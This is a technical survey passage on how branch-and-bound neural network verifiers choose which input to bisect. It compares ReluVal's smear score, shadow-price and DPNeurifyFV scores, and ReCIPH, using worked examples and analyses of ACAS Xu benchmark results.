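### Coordinates that never need a cut

ReluVal also uses the slope intervals to avoid bisecting some coordinates. If the interval for a coordinate contains no negative numbers, f cannot fall as that coordinate rises, so the minimum of f over the box lies at the coordinate's lower end. If the interval contains no positive numbers, the minimum lies at the upper end. ReluVal replaces the coordinate's interval with its two end values, though one end is enough for a lower bound on a single number f. Either way, the coordinate has no width left, so it is no longer a candidate for bisection.

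In the two-layer network, the slope in x1 lies in [0, 4], so the verifier can set x1 to 0 and bisect only x2. The effect is larger in the three-input example. The slopes in x1 and x2 are both positive, so the verifier sets x1 to −3 and x2 to −1. This leaves only x3 to bisect, which makes up for the smear rule's tendency to choose x2, and the proof takes 3 nodes.

It works so well there because x1 and x2 bypass the only unstable neuron. In a trained network, each input typically reaches the output through many unstable neurons, with weights of both signs, so the slope interval on a large box will usually include zero. The shortcut therefore applies mainly to small boxes deep in the tree. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues report that it reduced average depth by only 0.497% but running time by 16.91%, and that it helped especially when the trees were deep.

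Csendes and Ratz use a stronger version of the test in optimization. They look for minimum points where the slope is zero in every coordinate, so they can discard a box if any slope interval excludes zero. A verifier can't simply do the same, because the property must also hold on the boundary of the original box, where f may well take its smallest value.

### What the rule saved on ACAS Xu

ReluVal was far faster than Reluplex. It settled φ7 in about two and a half hours, while Reluplex had timed out on it. The speedup is only weak evidence that ReluVal's choice of coordinate helped, since ReluVal also bounds the network differently and spreads the boxes over many processor threads.

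Wang and colleagues measured the contribution of each of ReluVal's components. Compared with bisecting the inputs in a fixed order, influence analysis reduced the average depth of the search tree by 10.85% and the maximum depth by 10.65%. It also reduced running time by "up to 96.04%" according to the paper's text, though the caption of the results table describes this figure as an average. "Up to" is the more cautious reading.

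A 96.04% reduction in time is a speedup of about 25 times. A tree only a tenth shallower can give this speedup because the number of boxes grows exponentially with depth. In a balanced tree, where every path has the same length, each level doubles the number of boxes, so removing 4.7 levels is enough for a factor of 25.

Even so, the two figures don't fit a single balanced tree. If 4.7 levels were 10.85% of the original depth, the tree would have been about 43 levels deep, with nearly nine trillion boxes at the bottom. In a more realistic balanced tree of 20 levels, with about a million boxes, a 10.85% reduction removes 2.2 levels and makes the search about 4.5 times faster. For a 25-fold speedup, the rule would have to remove 23% of the depth.

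An average and a maximum can come from different runs. Suppose that the fixed sequence produces balanced trees of 20 levels on three problems, and that influence analysis removes 4.66 levels on one of them and 0.93 on each of the others. The average reduction in depth is then about 10.85%, and the best reduction in time is 96%, but the search is only about twice as fast on the other two problems. The published figures are compatible with this and many other patterns, so combining them does not give a typical speedup.

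Depth is also an unreliable guide to running time when trees are uneven, as Wang and colleagues found theirs often were. Some branches went so much deeper than others that most threads sat idle, so ReluVal had to redistribute the work. In the extreme case of a tree with one long branch, reducing the depth by 10.85% removes only about 10.85% of the boxes.

The comparison shows that considering slopes can save a lot of time over ignoring them. It doesn't show how the smear rule compares with bisecting the longest edge, because the baseline split dimensions in a fixed sequence. In the same experiments, replacing plain interval arithmetic with ReluVal's linear expressions reduced average depth by up to 49.28%, so tighter bounds seem to have shrunk the trees more than better cuts did.

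### Whether the search must end

Wang and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that every coordinate is cut equally finely, but the smear rule that ReluVal uses may cut one coordinate many times and never cut another. The proof therefore doesn't cover the smear rule, and the longest-edge rule's guarantee doesn't apply to it either.

Including the width in the score still provides some protection, because all the scores shrink to zero along any infinite path of the search tree. The network has finitely many neurons with three possible masks each, so the slope bounds can take only finitely many values. Let G be the largest. At least one coordinate is cut infinitely many times along the path, so its width shrinks to zero. Its score is at most G times its width, so the score shrinks to zero too. The rule cuts a coordinate only when no other score is higher, so all the other scores must also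 shrink to zero.

Suppose the rule eventually stops cutting a coordinate. Its width then stays fixed while its score goes to zero, so its slope bound must go to zero. The bound can take only finitely many values, so it must eventually equal zero. From then on, f doesn't depend on this coordinate, so the rule doesn't need to cut it again.

Csendes and Ratz prove a similar result for optimization. They call a rule balanced if, on every infinite path the algorithm follows, the rule keeps selecting every coordinate that started with positive width. They show that the boxes shrink to points exactly when the rule is balanced. The longest-edge rule is always balanced. The smear rule either behaves like a balanced rule or produces boxes that converge to a box of positive width on which every point is a minimum.

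One of their examples, the function x1²·x2⁴ on the unit square, shows how the rule can leave a coordinate uncut. If x1 ranges over [0, 1] and x2 over [0, b], the smear scores are 2b⁴ for x1 and 4b⁴ for x2. The score of x2 is always higher, so the rule never cuts x1 on these boxes. The boxes shrink towards the edge x2 = 0, where the function is zero for every x1.

For ReluVal this argument leaves a gap, because its bound on f can be loose even in a coordinate that f doesn't depend on. Consider a network with inputs x and y in [−1, 1] that computes r = ReLU(x), copies r through two separate neurons in the next layer, and outputs

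f = 0.5 + 0.1 y + (first copy of r) − (second copy of r).

The copies cancel, so f is at least 0.4. But the forward pass bounds the first copy from below by 0 and the second from above by 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.6 on f. The backward pass adds the slopes 1 and −1, correctly giving x zero influence on f. The score of x is therefore zero, so the rule always bisects y. The lower bound never rises above −0.4, however small the interval for y becomes.

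The monotonicity shortcut closes this gap if the verifier also applies it when the slope is exactly zero. The verifier can then fix x at −1, where r is 0 and the bound is 0.4. In general, fixing every coordinate whose slope bound is zero leaves only coordinates that the rule keeps cutting. All the remaining sides shrink, the bounds converge, and the search ends if the true minimum is positive.

The monotonicity shortcut also helps a verifier that follows Algorithm 3 as printed. That algorithm gives a coordinate whose slope is never positive a score of zero or less, so the verifier may never bisect it. But f is monotone in that coordinate, so the verifier can fix it at an endpoint of its interval instead.

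A rule that used the gradient without the width would have no such protection. In the three-input example, the slope bounds stay at 0.1, 3 and 1 until x3 is cut, so the rule would cut x2 every time and never finish, unless the shortcut removed x2 from the choice. Wang and colleagues describe their rule in prose as picking the input with the largest gradient, and include the width only in the formula and the algorithm.

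### Steep is not the same as loosely bounded

Rubies-Royo and colleagues object that the slope bounds may be very loose. In the two-layer network, for example, the slope in x1 is 0, 2 or 3, depending on which neurons are on, but the backward pass allows values up to 4. A slope of 4 would require neuron n3 to be off when the pass computes the slope through r1 and on when it computes the slope through r2. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule out such contradictions, and a deeper network has more places where they can occur.

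This looseness tends to be worst near the root, where a poor cut does the most harm because it affects the whole tree below it. The boxes there are large, many neurons are unstable and the masks are mostly [0, 1], so the scores largely reflect the sizes of the weights. Further down, more neurons are stable and the scores become accurate, but a poor cut there wastes work only in a small subtree.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues also point out that even an exact slope bound can mislead, because f may reach that slope only in a tiny part of the box. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and f contains the term 100 ReLU(x − 0.99). This term's slope is 100 on the last hundredth of the interval and zero elsewhere. The smear score is 100, although the term never changes f by more than 1.

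Their more fundamental objection is that sensitivity is the wrong thing to measure. An input can strongly affect f without passing through any of the unstable neurons that make the bounds loose. In the three-input example, x2 accounts for 6 of the total score of 8.4 but none of the relaxation error. Bisecting x2 narrows the range of f on both halves but doesn't raise the bound on the worse half. Rubies-Royo and colleagues score the unstable neurons instead, and in their comparison on φ3, gradient splitting produced the larger tree.

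Research on optimization also supports the view that a narrow range is the wrong goal. *Interval Analysis* describes a large numerical study of rules that evaluate both halves before choosing a dimension. The rules that made the computed range narrowest were not the most efficient. Rules with other goals, such as raising the lower bound on the worse half, worked better, though the smear rule often chose the same dimension as they did.

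Multiplying a coordinate's width by the width of its slope interval, g_up − g_low, instead of by the largest slope would remove the preference for x2. Csendes and Ratz also tested this rule, which is due to Hansen and Walster. If f is linear in a coordinate, the slope interval has zero width, so the score is zero. In the three-input example, x1 and x2 both score 0 and x3 scores 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, so the proof takes 3 nodes. The rule suits linear bounds because a linear expression can match a function exactly only where the slope is constant.

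In the optimization tests that *Interval Analysis* summarizes, the Hansen–Walster rule came a close second to the smear rule. That ranking may not hold for neural networks, because many of the tests used plain interval arithmetic, which can lose precision even on linear terms, whereas ReluVal's expressions represent those terms exactly. Both scores depend on the same backward pass, so loose slope bounds can distort either one.

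## Scores that target unstable neurons

If the bounds are loose because of the unstable neurons, a selection rule can choose the cut that does most to narrow those neurons' ranges or make them stable. Rubies-Royo and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2019 as a replacement for smear scores. For each possible cut, it predicts the resulting input range of every hidden neuron. Kern and colleagues later used a similar idea in a rule that needs less computation, which they built for their verifier, DPNeurifyFV.

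### Shadow prices

Rubies-Royo and colleagues bound each neuron's input, layer by layer, using linear programs, which find the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. For a neuron with input z, one program finds a lower bound l and another finds an upper bound u. The constraints are the bounds of the box, such as x1 ≤ 3, and the triangles of the neurons in earlier layers. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so one box can take up to 600 linear programs.

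Along with the optimum, the solver returns a dual variable, also called a shadow price, for each constraint. It measures how fast the optimum would change if the constraint moved slightly. Here the relevant constraints are the faces of the box. If the face x2 ≤ 2 has a dual variable of 1 in the program for u, moving the face inward by 0.1 lowers u by 0.1. The solver computes dual variables anyway, so obtaining them takes almost no extra time.

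For the first layer, the verifier can compute the rates from the dual variables alone. In later layers, moving a face also has an indirect effect, because it changes l and u for earlier neurons, and therefore the triangles that serve as constraints in the later programs. Rubies-Royo and colleagues account for this with the chain rule, combining each neuron's own dual variables with the rates of the neurons in earlier layers to get its rate. The verifier can therefore compute all the rates in one forward pass.

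Bisecting a coordinate moves one face of the box to the centre. The rule multiplies each rate by the distance the face moves, which is half the width of the box in that coordinate, and adds the result to the current bound. This gives a predicted l and u for every neuron. The score of the cut is the sum over all hidden neurons of

−max(0, u) · min(0, l),

and the rule chooses the coordinate with the lowest score. A neuron that the cut should make stable contributes zero. For a neuron that stays unstable, the term is u·|l|, which is twice the area of its triangle, since the triangle has a base of |l| and a height of u. The rule therefore minimizes the total area of the predicted triangles.

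In the three-input example, f = 3.8 + 0.1 x1 + 3 x2 + 2 ReLU(x3) − x3, the only unstable neuron has l = −0.9 and u = 0.9. Cutting x1 or x2 doesn't change this range, so each scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cutting x3 makes either l or u zero in each half, so x3 scores 0. The rule cuts x3 first, and a verifier that bounds the ReLU from below by 0 finishes in 3 nodes.

### A prediction by hand

The two-layer network from the discussion of smear scores shows the indirect effect. Its inputs are x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [0, 2]. Two of its four hidden neurons are stable. The two unstable neurons have pre-activations n2 = x2 − x1 − 1 and n3 = r1 − 2 r2, where r1 = 3 − x1 − x2 and r2 = ReLU(n2).

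On the whole box, n2 ranges from −2 to 1, so the upper side of its triangle is r2 ≤ (n2 + 2)/3. With this constraint, the linear programs bound n3 between −1.33 and 3. The two products sum to 1 × 2 + 3 × 1.33 = 6.

If the verifier cuts x2 at 1 and keeps the lower half, the face x2 ≤ 2 moves inward by 1. The upper bound on n2 falls at a rate of 1, from 1 to 0. The lower bound on n3 rises at a rate of 5/3 with the triangle fixed. The triangle also shrinks as the upper bound on n2 falls, which adds 8/9. The predicted lower bound on n3 is therefore −1.33 + 1.67 + 0.89, or about 1.22. Solving the linear programs again on the smaller box gives 1.

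| Half | Predicted n2 | Predicted n3 | Recomputed n3 | Predicted score | Recomputed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 at most 1 | −2 to 0 | 1.22 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 at least 1 | −1 to 1 | −1.11 to 2 | −1 to 2 | 3.22 | 3 |
| x1 at most 0.5 | −1.5 to 1 | −1.06 to 3 | −1.1 to 3 | 4.67 | 4.8 |
| x1 at least 0.5 | −2 to 0.5 | −0.89 to 2.5 | −0.8 to 2.5 | 3.22 | 3 |

The predictions are close, but the two halves of a cut can have very different scores. The published algorithm scores only one half for each coordinate, and its description doesn't specify which. If it scores the lower halves, it picks x2, which scores 0 against 4.67 for x1. If it scores the upper halves, the coordinates tie at 3.22, and it keeps x1 because x1 comes first. An implementation could avoid this ambiguity by scoring both halves and adding the results.

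### Node counts on ACAS Xu

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their rule with a gradient baseline, their own implementation of the smear score. Both rules ran in the same Python program, which used the commercial solver Gurobi for the linear programs. The program did not run in parallel and had a three-hour limit for each network. This is a cleaner comparison than one between two separate tools, because the bounding method and the search order are the same. But the baseline differs from ReluVal in that it bounds the slopes of all the outputs instead of the slope of f, and its description doesn't include the monotonicity shortcut.

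| Property | Networks | Nodes, gradient | Nodes, shadow prices | Time, shadow prices ÷ gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| φ2 | 30 settled by both | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| φ3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| φ4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| φ5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| φ6 | 1 | over 1,808 (timeout) | 1,210 | below 0.68 |
| φ7 | 1 | over 1,269 (timeout) | over 983 (timeout) | – |
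| φ8 | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| φ9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| φ10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

The node counts must be totals over all the networks. A single tree with about 464 nodes would have about 232 leaves, at an average depth of at least 7.9, but the average depth for gradient splitting on φ3 was only 4.96. An average φ3 network therefore took about 11 nodes with the gradient rule and 4 with shadow prices. Shadow prices reduced the total number of cuts from 211 to 61. This is the largest reduction in the table, but the trees were small, and the totals don't show whether it was spread over many networks or came from a few hard ones.

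Property φ1 is a better test of harder proofs, since it holds on all 45 networks and takes over a hundred nodes per network on average. On φ1, the new rule saved only 13% of the nodes. Property φ4 hardly distinguishes the rules, because all 42 networks together needed only 21 cuts with one rule and 20 with the other. Properties φ5 to φ10 were each tested on a single network, so those six results are much weaker evidence than the results for φ1 and φ3.

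Properties φ2 and φ8 need separate treatment because they are false on the networks that the program settled, so their node counts depend partly on how soon it happens to find a counterexample. The program's search for counterexamples is unusual because it checks whole boxes rather than individual points. It keeps bisecting until it reaches a box with no unstable neurons, where the computed outputs are exact, and then checks whether any of those outputs violate the property.

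On φ2, the gradient rule ran out of time on four of 34 networks and the shadow-price rule on two of those four. Rubies-Royo and colleagues suggest that their shadow-price rule did better because it steers towards boxes where every neuron is stable. This is plausible, but most verifiers don't need to reach such a box. A verifier that tests the centre of every box might find the same counterexamples much earlier with either rule, so the advantage might not carry over to it. With the timeouts included, the totals are 17,619 nodes for the gradient rule and 6,927 for the shadow-price rule, with a time ratio of 0.56. But these totals include unfinished trees, and the time limit largely determines the ratio, because the gradient rule's four timeouts take twelve hours and the shadow-price rule's two take six.

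On φ8 the new rule produced a shallower tree than the gradient rule, with an average depth of 18.3 compared with 24.1, but needed 245 nodes instead of 95. A tree with 95 nodes has 48 leaves, and their average depth can't exceed about 24.5, the value for a tree with a single long branch. The gradient tree is close to this limit, so the search must have gone almost straight down to a counterexample. The shadow-price search explored more side branches before it found one. This result is weak evidence against the rule because it comes from a depth-first search on a false property, with only one network.

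Computing the score took little extra time. On φ1, φ3 and φ9, the time per node was within about 2% of the baseline's, though on φ10 it was 29% higher. But this program takes so long to process each node that any rule would seem to add little time. The shadow-price run on φ7 processed about 983 nodes in three hours, or one every 11 seconds.

### DPNeurifyFV's cheaper score

Verifiers that propagate linear expressions instead of solving linear programs have no dual variables, so Kern and colleagues estimate the effect of a cut from the expressions. For each neuron, their verifier already has a lower and an upper linear expression in the inputs. Let a_ij and b_ij be the coefficients of input i in the lower and upper expressions for neuron j, and let w_i be the width of the box in that input.

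If the expressions stay the same, bisecting input i raises the neuron's lower bound by |a_ij|·w_i/2 on one half and leaves it unchanged on the other. Similarly, its upper bound falls by |b_ij|·w_i/2 on one of the halves. Adding up these improvements over all the unstable neurons gives the score

s_i = ½ · w_i · Σ_j (|a_ij| + |b_ij|).

The verifier bisects the input with the highest score. In the three-input example, x3 scores ½ × 1.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.8, while x1 and x2 score 0 because the unstable neuron doesn't depend on them. The proof again takes 3 nodes.

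Kern and colleagues adapted the idea from *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021), which chooses which neuron to split by estimating the split's indirect effect on the relaxations of later neurons. They say that *DEEPSPLIT* requires the lines bounding each ReLU from above and below to be parallel. Their version also works when the slopes differ.

Unlike the area score, this score doesn't account for how close a neuron is to becoming stable. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −100 to 1. Lowering the upper bound by 1 would make the neuron stable, while raising the lower bound by 1 would barely help. DPNeurifyFV's score counts both changes equally, but the area score would fall from 100 to 0 in the first case and to 99 in the second.

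### Fresh variables

DPNeurifyFV also computes tighter bounds than ReluVal, so its results are not due to the selection rule alone. Its main improvement is the use of fresh variables, which Kern and colleagues took from NeuroDiff, a tool for comparing two networks. A later calculation may add an unstable neuron's output in one place and subtract it in another. Without fresh variables, the verifier may then use the neuron's lower expression where the output is added and its upper expression where it is subtracted, although the neuron has only one value at a time.

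The verifier prevents this by replacing the neuron's output with a fresh variable, v, and storing the two expressions. It then propagates v as if it were another input and substitutes the stored expressions only to compute a number. In the earlier network, f = 0.5 + 0.1 y + (first copy of r) − (second copy of r), and ReluVal's lower bound was −0.6. Replacing r with v makes the two copies cancel and raises the bound to 0.4, the true minimum, without any cut.

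Fresh variables also have drawbacks. Each one makes the expressions longer and hides the original inputs, so terms in those inputs can no longer cancel in later layers. NeuroDiff introduces the variables as early in the network as possible, which Kern and colleagues found could make the bounds worse when there were many variables. They therefore used at most 20, and in each layer gave them to no more than half of the neurons not fixed at zero. Within a layer, they gave priority to unstable neurons with wide ranges.

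### How much the splitting rule contributed

Kern and colleagues tested the full tool and several reduced versions on the same 180 ACAS Xu instances used to test ZoPE, again with a limit of 60 seconds per instance. The times below cover only the instances each version settled.

| Version | Settled (of 180) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DPNeurifyFV | 178 | 52.7 |
| Without the new splitting rule | 177 | 345.8 |
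| Without fresh variables | 169 | 1,390.9 |
| With NeuroDiff's choice of fresh variables | 178 | 76.4 |
| Testing the centre of each box for counterexamples | 178 | 66.3 |

Removing the splitting rule made the tool about 6.6 times slower. Finding 45 counterexamples took 100 seconds instead of 13, and completing about 130 proofs took 246 seconds instead of 40. The replacement was presumably the longest-edge rule, since the tool builds on ZoPE's code, which uses that rule.

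A total can still exaggerate the typical saving. With a 60-second limit, as few as five hard instances could account for the entire 293-second difference. Counting each unsettled instance as 60 seconds also reduces the factor from 6.6 to about 3. Kern and colleagues report times rather than node counts, but the score takes so little computation that most of the saving probably came from smaller trees.

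Fresh variables mattered even more. The version without them used the new splitting rule but settled nine fewer instances than the full tool and took 26 times as long on those it settled. ZoPE, which cuts the longest edge and uses different bounds, settled more instances than this version in far less time, so the splitting rule could not compensate for loose bounds. Kern and colleagues did not report a version with neither improvement, so their results don't show how much the rule would help a verifier without fresh variables. They also note that the improvements often work only in combination.

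The results also don't show which of the two neuron-based scores is better, because Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared theirs with gradients and Kern and colleagues compared theirs probably with the longest edge.

### Where first-order predictions fail

Both rules assume that a bound keeps changing at its current rate while a face moves halfway across the box. This assumption works best for small moves, but the moves are largest at the root, where mistakes do the most harm.

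The shadow-price rule can underestimate or overestimate how much a split improves the bounds. If the triangles stayed fixed, the true bounds would always improve at least as much as predicted, because the minimum of a linear program is a convex function of the position of a face. But the triangles also change, and the effect of that change can be smaller than its initial rate suggests. In the two-layer network, the rule predicted a lower bound of 1.22 for n3 on the half with x2 at most 1, but the recomputed bound was 1.

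The prediction can also miss most of an improvement. Suppose the verifier applies the same method to the output f = 3.5 + r3 − r4 of that network, where r3 = ReLU(n3) and r4 = r1 + r2. The linear program gives a lower bound of 1.1 on the whole box, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.4. The constraint x2 ≤ 2 isn't tight at this point, so its dual variable is zero. The prediction therefore includes only the indirect effect through the triangle of n2, which gives a bound of about 2.1 on the half with x2 at most 1. The true bound there is 3.5, because the cut removes the minimizing point and makes both neurons stable.

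DPNeurifyFV computes its score as if the expressions didn't change, so the score leaves out the indirect effect. Tighter ranges in one layer usually improve the expressions in the next, so the score underestimates the benefit of many cuts. Occasionally a cut makes an expression worse. DPNeurifyFV uses either 0 or z as the line below an unstable ReLU, depending on whether the range extends further below zero or above it. A cut can switch the line from one to the other, which may loosen the bounds on later neurons. Kern and colleagues limit this loosening by keeping the parent box's bound for any neuron whose new bound is looser.

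A verifier can avoid these errors by actually bounding the halves before it chooses, but this takes much longer than reading off a rate.

### Unstable neurons that hardly affect the property

Neither score measures how much an unstable neuron matters to the property. Suppose we add 0.01 ReLU(x1) to the three-input example. The new neuron's input ranges from −3 to 3, so its triangle is much larger than that of ReLU(x3), but its effect on f is tiny. The area score is now 0.81 for cutting x1, 9.81 for x2 and 9 for x3. DPNeurifyFV's score is 6 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1.8 for x3. Both rules cut x1 first, and a verifier that bounds each unstable ReLU from below by 0 then needs 7 nodes instead of 3.

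The scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale inside the network. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function and the bounds on f stay the same. But the neuron's term in the area score grows a hundredfold, and its term in DPNeurifyFV's score grows tenfold. The longest-edge rule similarly depends on the units of the inputs.

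VeryDiff, a verifier that checks whether two networks behave alike, takes the output into account. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describes its score as the sum of an input's direct and indirect influences, multiplied by the input's width. The direct influence is the size of the input's coefficient in the output's linear expression. The indirect influence comes from the unstable neurons, each of which adds an error term to the output. For each neuron, the score multiplies the size of that term by the input's influence on the neuron. A neuron like the added ReLU(x1) contributes almost nothing because its error term in the output is so small.

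But including the direct influence brings back the smear score's weakness. In the original three-input example, before the final multiplication by width, x2 scores 3, x3 about 0.4 and x1 0.3, so VeryDiff would favour x2, the steep input that causes no relaxation error. There is little evidence on how well the score works. *Revisiting Differential Verification* reports that it did better than simpler rules in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) has since adapted it to robustness over a whole input space.

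*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) tests a related score. Its verifier encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope and measures the zonotope's size. An input's score is its half-width times the rate at which the zonotope's size grows with that half-width. Because the rate comes from the enclosure instead of the network itself, it includes the effect of relaxation errors. Compared with a score based on the network's gradient at the centre of the box, this score reduced the average number of subproblems on ACAS Xu from 8,580.5 to 620.3 and raised the share of instances settled from 98.4% to 99.5%.

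This is a large improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the input coordinate. The verifier can also split neurons, using a similar score, and it shrinks each box by discarding inputs it has already proved safe. One instance with 430,403 subproblems also accounts for more than a quarter of the gradient rule's average. The score also measures the size of the output set, so it can still favour steep inputs. In the three-input example, it is about 2.95 for x2, 0.07 for x3 and 0.03 for x1.

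## ReCIPH: scoring inputs by the coefficients of the verifier's own bounds

A verifier that propagates linear expressions through the network computes a lower and an upper linear bound on f over each box, and each bound has a coefficient for every input. ReCIPH ("Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic") uses these coefficients to choose which input dimension to bisect next. The rule first appeared in a workshop paper, *ReCIPH* (2022). Durand's doctoral thesis, *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (2025), gives the exact formula and a larger set of experiments.

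### The formula

Suppose the verifier has shown that a·x + c ≤ f(x) ≤ b·x + d on the whole box. Let w_i be the width of the box in input i. The ReCIPH score of that input is

ρ_i = w_i · |a_i + b_i| / 2,

and the verifier bisects the input with the highest score. In words, the score is the average of the two coefficients, without its sign, times the width.

The rule also works with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes how a verifier propagates one. Each input starts as the centre of its interval plus the interval's half-width times a symbol ε_i, which ranges over [−1, 1]. Linear layers preserve this form exactly, and each unstable ReLU adds a new symbol for its relaxation error. At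 the output, f is a constant plus a multiple of each symbol.

A zonotope gives parallel linear bounds, so a_i and b_i are equal. The coefficient of ε_i at the output is a_i·w_i/2, and the ReCIPH score is twice its absolute value. The coefficient already includes the width w_i, so an implementation that computes the score from it would count the width twice if it multiplied by w_i again.

A property may involve several comparisons between outputs. If all of them must hold, Durand averages the scores over the comparisons. If only one must hold, as in φ3, he uses the scores of the comparison closest to being proved. These choices assume the property is true, and a user who expects it to be false can swap them.

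Lemesle and colleagues write the score as coefficient times width, summed over the outputs, with no absolute value. Taken literally, this formula would rank an input with a steep negative coefficient last. ReluVal's printed algorithm has a similar flaw, and in both cases it is safer to implement the score with absolute values.

### Compared with the smear score

Both scores multiply a width by a slope, so neither depends on the units of the inputs. When every neuron is stable, a_i and b_i both equal the true slope and the two scores agree, but the verifier doesn't need to cut such a box.

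The two scores differ when neurons are unstable. The smear score takes the worst case over all slopes from 0 to 1 for each unstable neuron. ReCIPH uses the slopes of the relaxation, which depend on how much of the neuron's range is positive. The earlier term 100 ReLU(x − 0.99), with x in [0, 1], has a smear score of 100 although it changes f by at most 1. The relaxation's upper line has slope 0.01 and its lower line has slope 0. Multiplying by 100 gives coefficients of 1 and 0, so the ReCIPH score is 0.5.

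ReCIPH also needs no backward pass to bound the gradient. The verifier already has the coefficients from computing the bound, so scoring five inputs takes only a few additions and multiplications. *Closing the Loop* describes this reuse as typical of low-compute scores for input splits.

The verifier loses the monotonicity shortcut, because a coefficient does not bound the slope of f. In the three-input example, x3 has a coefficient of −1 in both ReluVal's lower and upper lines, although f rises with x3 once x3 is positive. Fixing x3 at its upper end because of these coefficients would miss the true minimum.

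### Nine nodes on the three-input example

The example is f = 3.8 + 0.1 x1 + 3 x2 + 2 ReLU(x3) − x3. Durand's main experiments use DeepPoly, a bounding method equivalent to CROWN. DeepPoly's upper bound on the ReLU is the chord ½x3 + 0.45. Its lower bound is 0 because the neuron's input range extends no further above zero than below.

| Input | Lower coefficient | Upper coefficient | Width | ReCIPH score |
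|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| x3 | −1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

ReCIPH first bisects x2 three times. Each time, the verifier verifies the upper piece, but the bound on the lower piece stays at −0.4. By then the score of x2 has fallen to 0.75, so ReCIPH bisects x3 and the proof ends with 9 nodes. The smear rule needs 7 nodes and the longest-edge rule needs 19. With ReluVal's constant upper line, x3 scores 1.8 and ReCIPH also needs 7 nodes.

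A zonotope proves the property at the root because its lower line has slope one half. The coefficient of x3 is then zero, and x3 appears in the output only through the symbol for the neuron's error.

### When the coefficients cancel

A score of zero does not mean that an input is irrelevant. Consider

f = 0.5 + 0.1 y + 4 ReLU(x) − x,

with x and y in [−1, 1]. The true minimum is 0.4. DeepPoly's lower coefficient for x is −1 and its upper coefficient is 4·½ − 1 = 1, so they cancel and x scores 0. The score of y is 0.2. ReCIPH therefore cuts y, and since this changes nothing about x, it cuts y again on every later box. The lower bound never rises above −0.4 and the search never ends, although a single cut of x would prove the property.

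Averaging the magnitudes |a_i| and |b_i| instead would give x a score of 2 and finish in 3 nodes. This would not fix every case, because coefficients from different neurons can cancel too. If f contains |x − ½| + |x + ½| with x in [−1, 1], a zonotope's lower coefficients for the two terms are −½ and ½. The zonotope gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the sum, whose true minimum is 1, yet x again scores 0.

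Exact cancellation should be rare in a trained network. Near-cancellation only delays the useful cut, because each time the verifier cuts another input, that input's score halves. An occasional longest-edge cut, as Boetius and colleagues use for lookahead, would ensure that every side keeps shrinking.

Durand also raises a concern about convergence, because DeepPoly's bounds can become looser when a box shrinks. He reports that repeated splitting still works well in practice. Boetius and colleagues' convergence proof for CROWN supports this, since it holds even if some cuts don't improve the bounds.

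### Box counts on ACAS Xu

Durand compared longest edge, a reimplemented gradient smear, and ReCIPH in PyRAT, a verifier developed at the French research institute CEA. All three rules used DeepPoly bounds. The table gives the total number of boxes that PyRAT bounded. The order of the search should not affect these counts, because Durand left out false properties, most of which took much longer to run.

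| Property | Networks | Longest edge | Gradient smear | ReCIPH | Longest edge ÷ ReCIPH | Smear ÷ ReCIPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 68,467 | 16,521 | 15,289 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| φ3 | 42 | 319,306 | 209,924 | 16,140 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| φ4 | 42 | 25,906 | 2,206 | 1,828 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| φ5 | 1 | 142,637 | 29,169 | 7,023 | 20.3 | 4.2 |
| φ9 | 1 | 3,055 | 3,877 | 2,395 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| φ10 | 1 | 1,331 | 217 | 335 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

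These figures compare the smear score with the longest edge, which ReluVal's own experiments did not do. The smear score needed fewer boxes on five of the six properties, by factors of 1.5 to 12. ReCIPH beat the longest edge on all six.

ReCIPH's advantage over the smear score is less consistent. On φ1 and φ4, which together cover 87 proofs, ReCIPH saved only 7% and 17% of the boxes. It saved far more on φ3 and φ5, but φ5 is a single network, and very few networks probably account for most of the φ3 total. In a separate timing test, Durand excluded two φ3 networks because another tool timed out on them. PyRAT with ReCIPH took 15.5 seconds on the other 40. At its average of 7 to 9 milliseconds per box on φ1 and φ4, it would have processed about 2,000 boxes in that time, so the two excluded networks would account for nearly nine-tenths of the 16,140 boxes ReCIPH used on φ3. The other tool also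 used gradient scores, so the same two networks may well account for most of the smear total.

The smear baseline may also be weaker than it should be. Durand describes it as multiplying the width by the upper end of the gradient interval, which is what ReluVal's printed algorithm does. If his program follows that description, it ignores steep negative slopes, and a corrected version might perform closer to ReCIPH.

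The number of boxes also depends on how tight the bounds are. Using linear programs and gradient scores, Rubies-Royo and colleagues proved φ3 on 42 networks in 464 boxes, while PyRAT, with its faster, looser bounds, took 209,924. A verifier with loose bounds has to choose many more cuts, so a good rule for choosing them can help it more.

### The time spent on scoring

On one φ4 network, PyRAT spent 39 of 51 seconds computing gradient scores. All other work took 12 seconds, so the smear rule would need a tree about four times smaller than ReCIPH's to finish first. On φ10, the only property where the smear rule had the smaller tree, its tree was only 1.5 times smaller.

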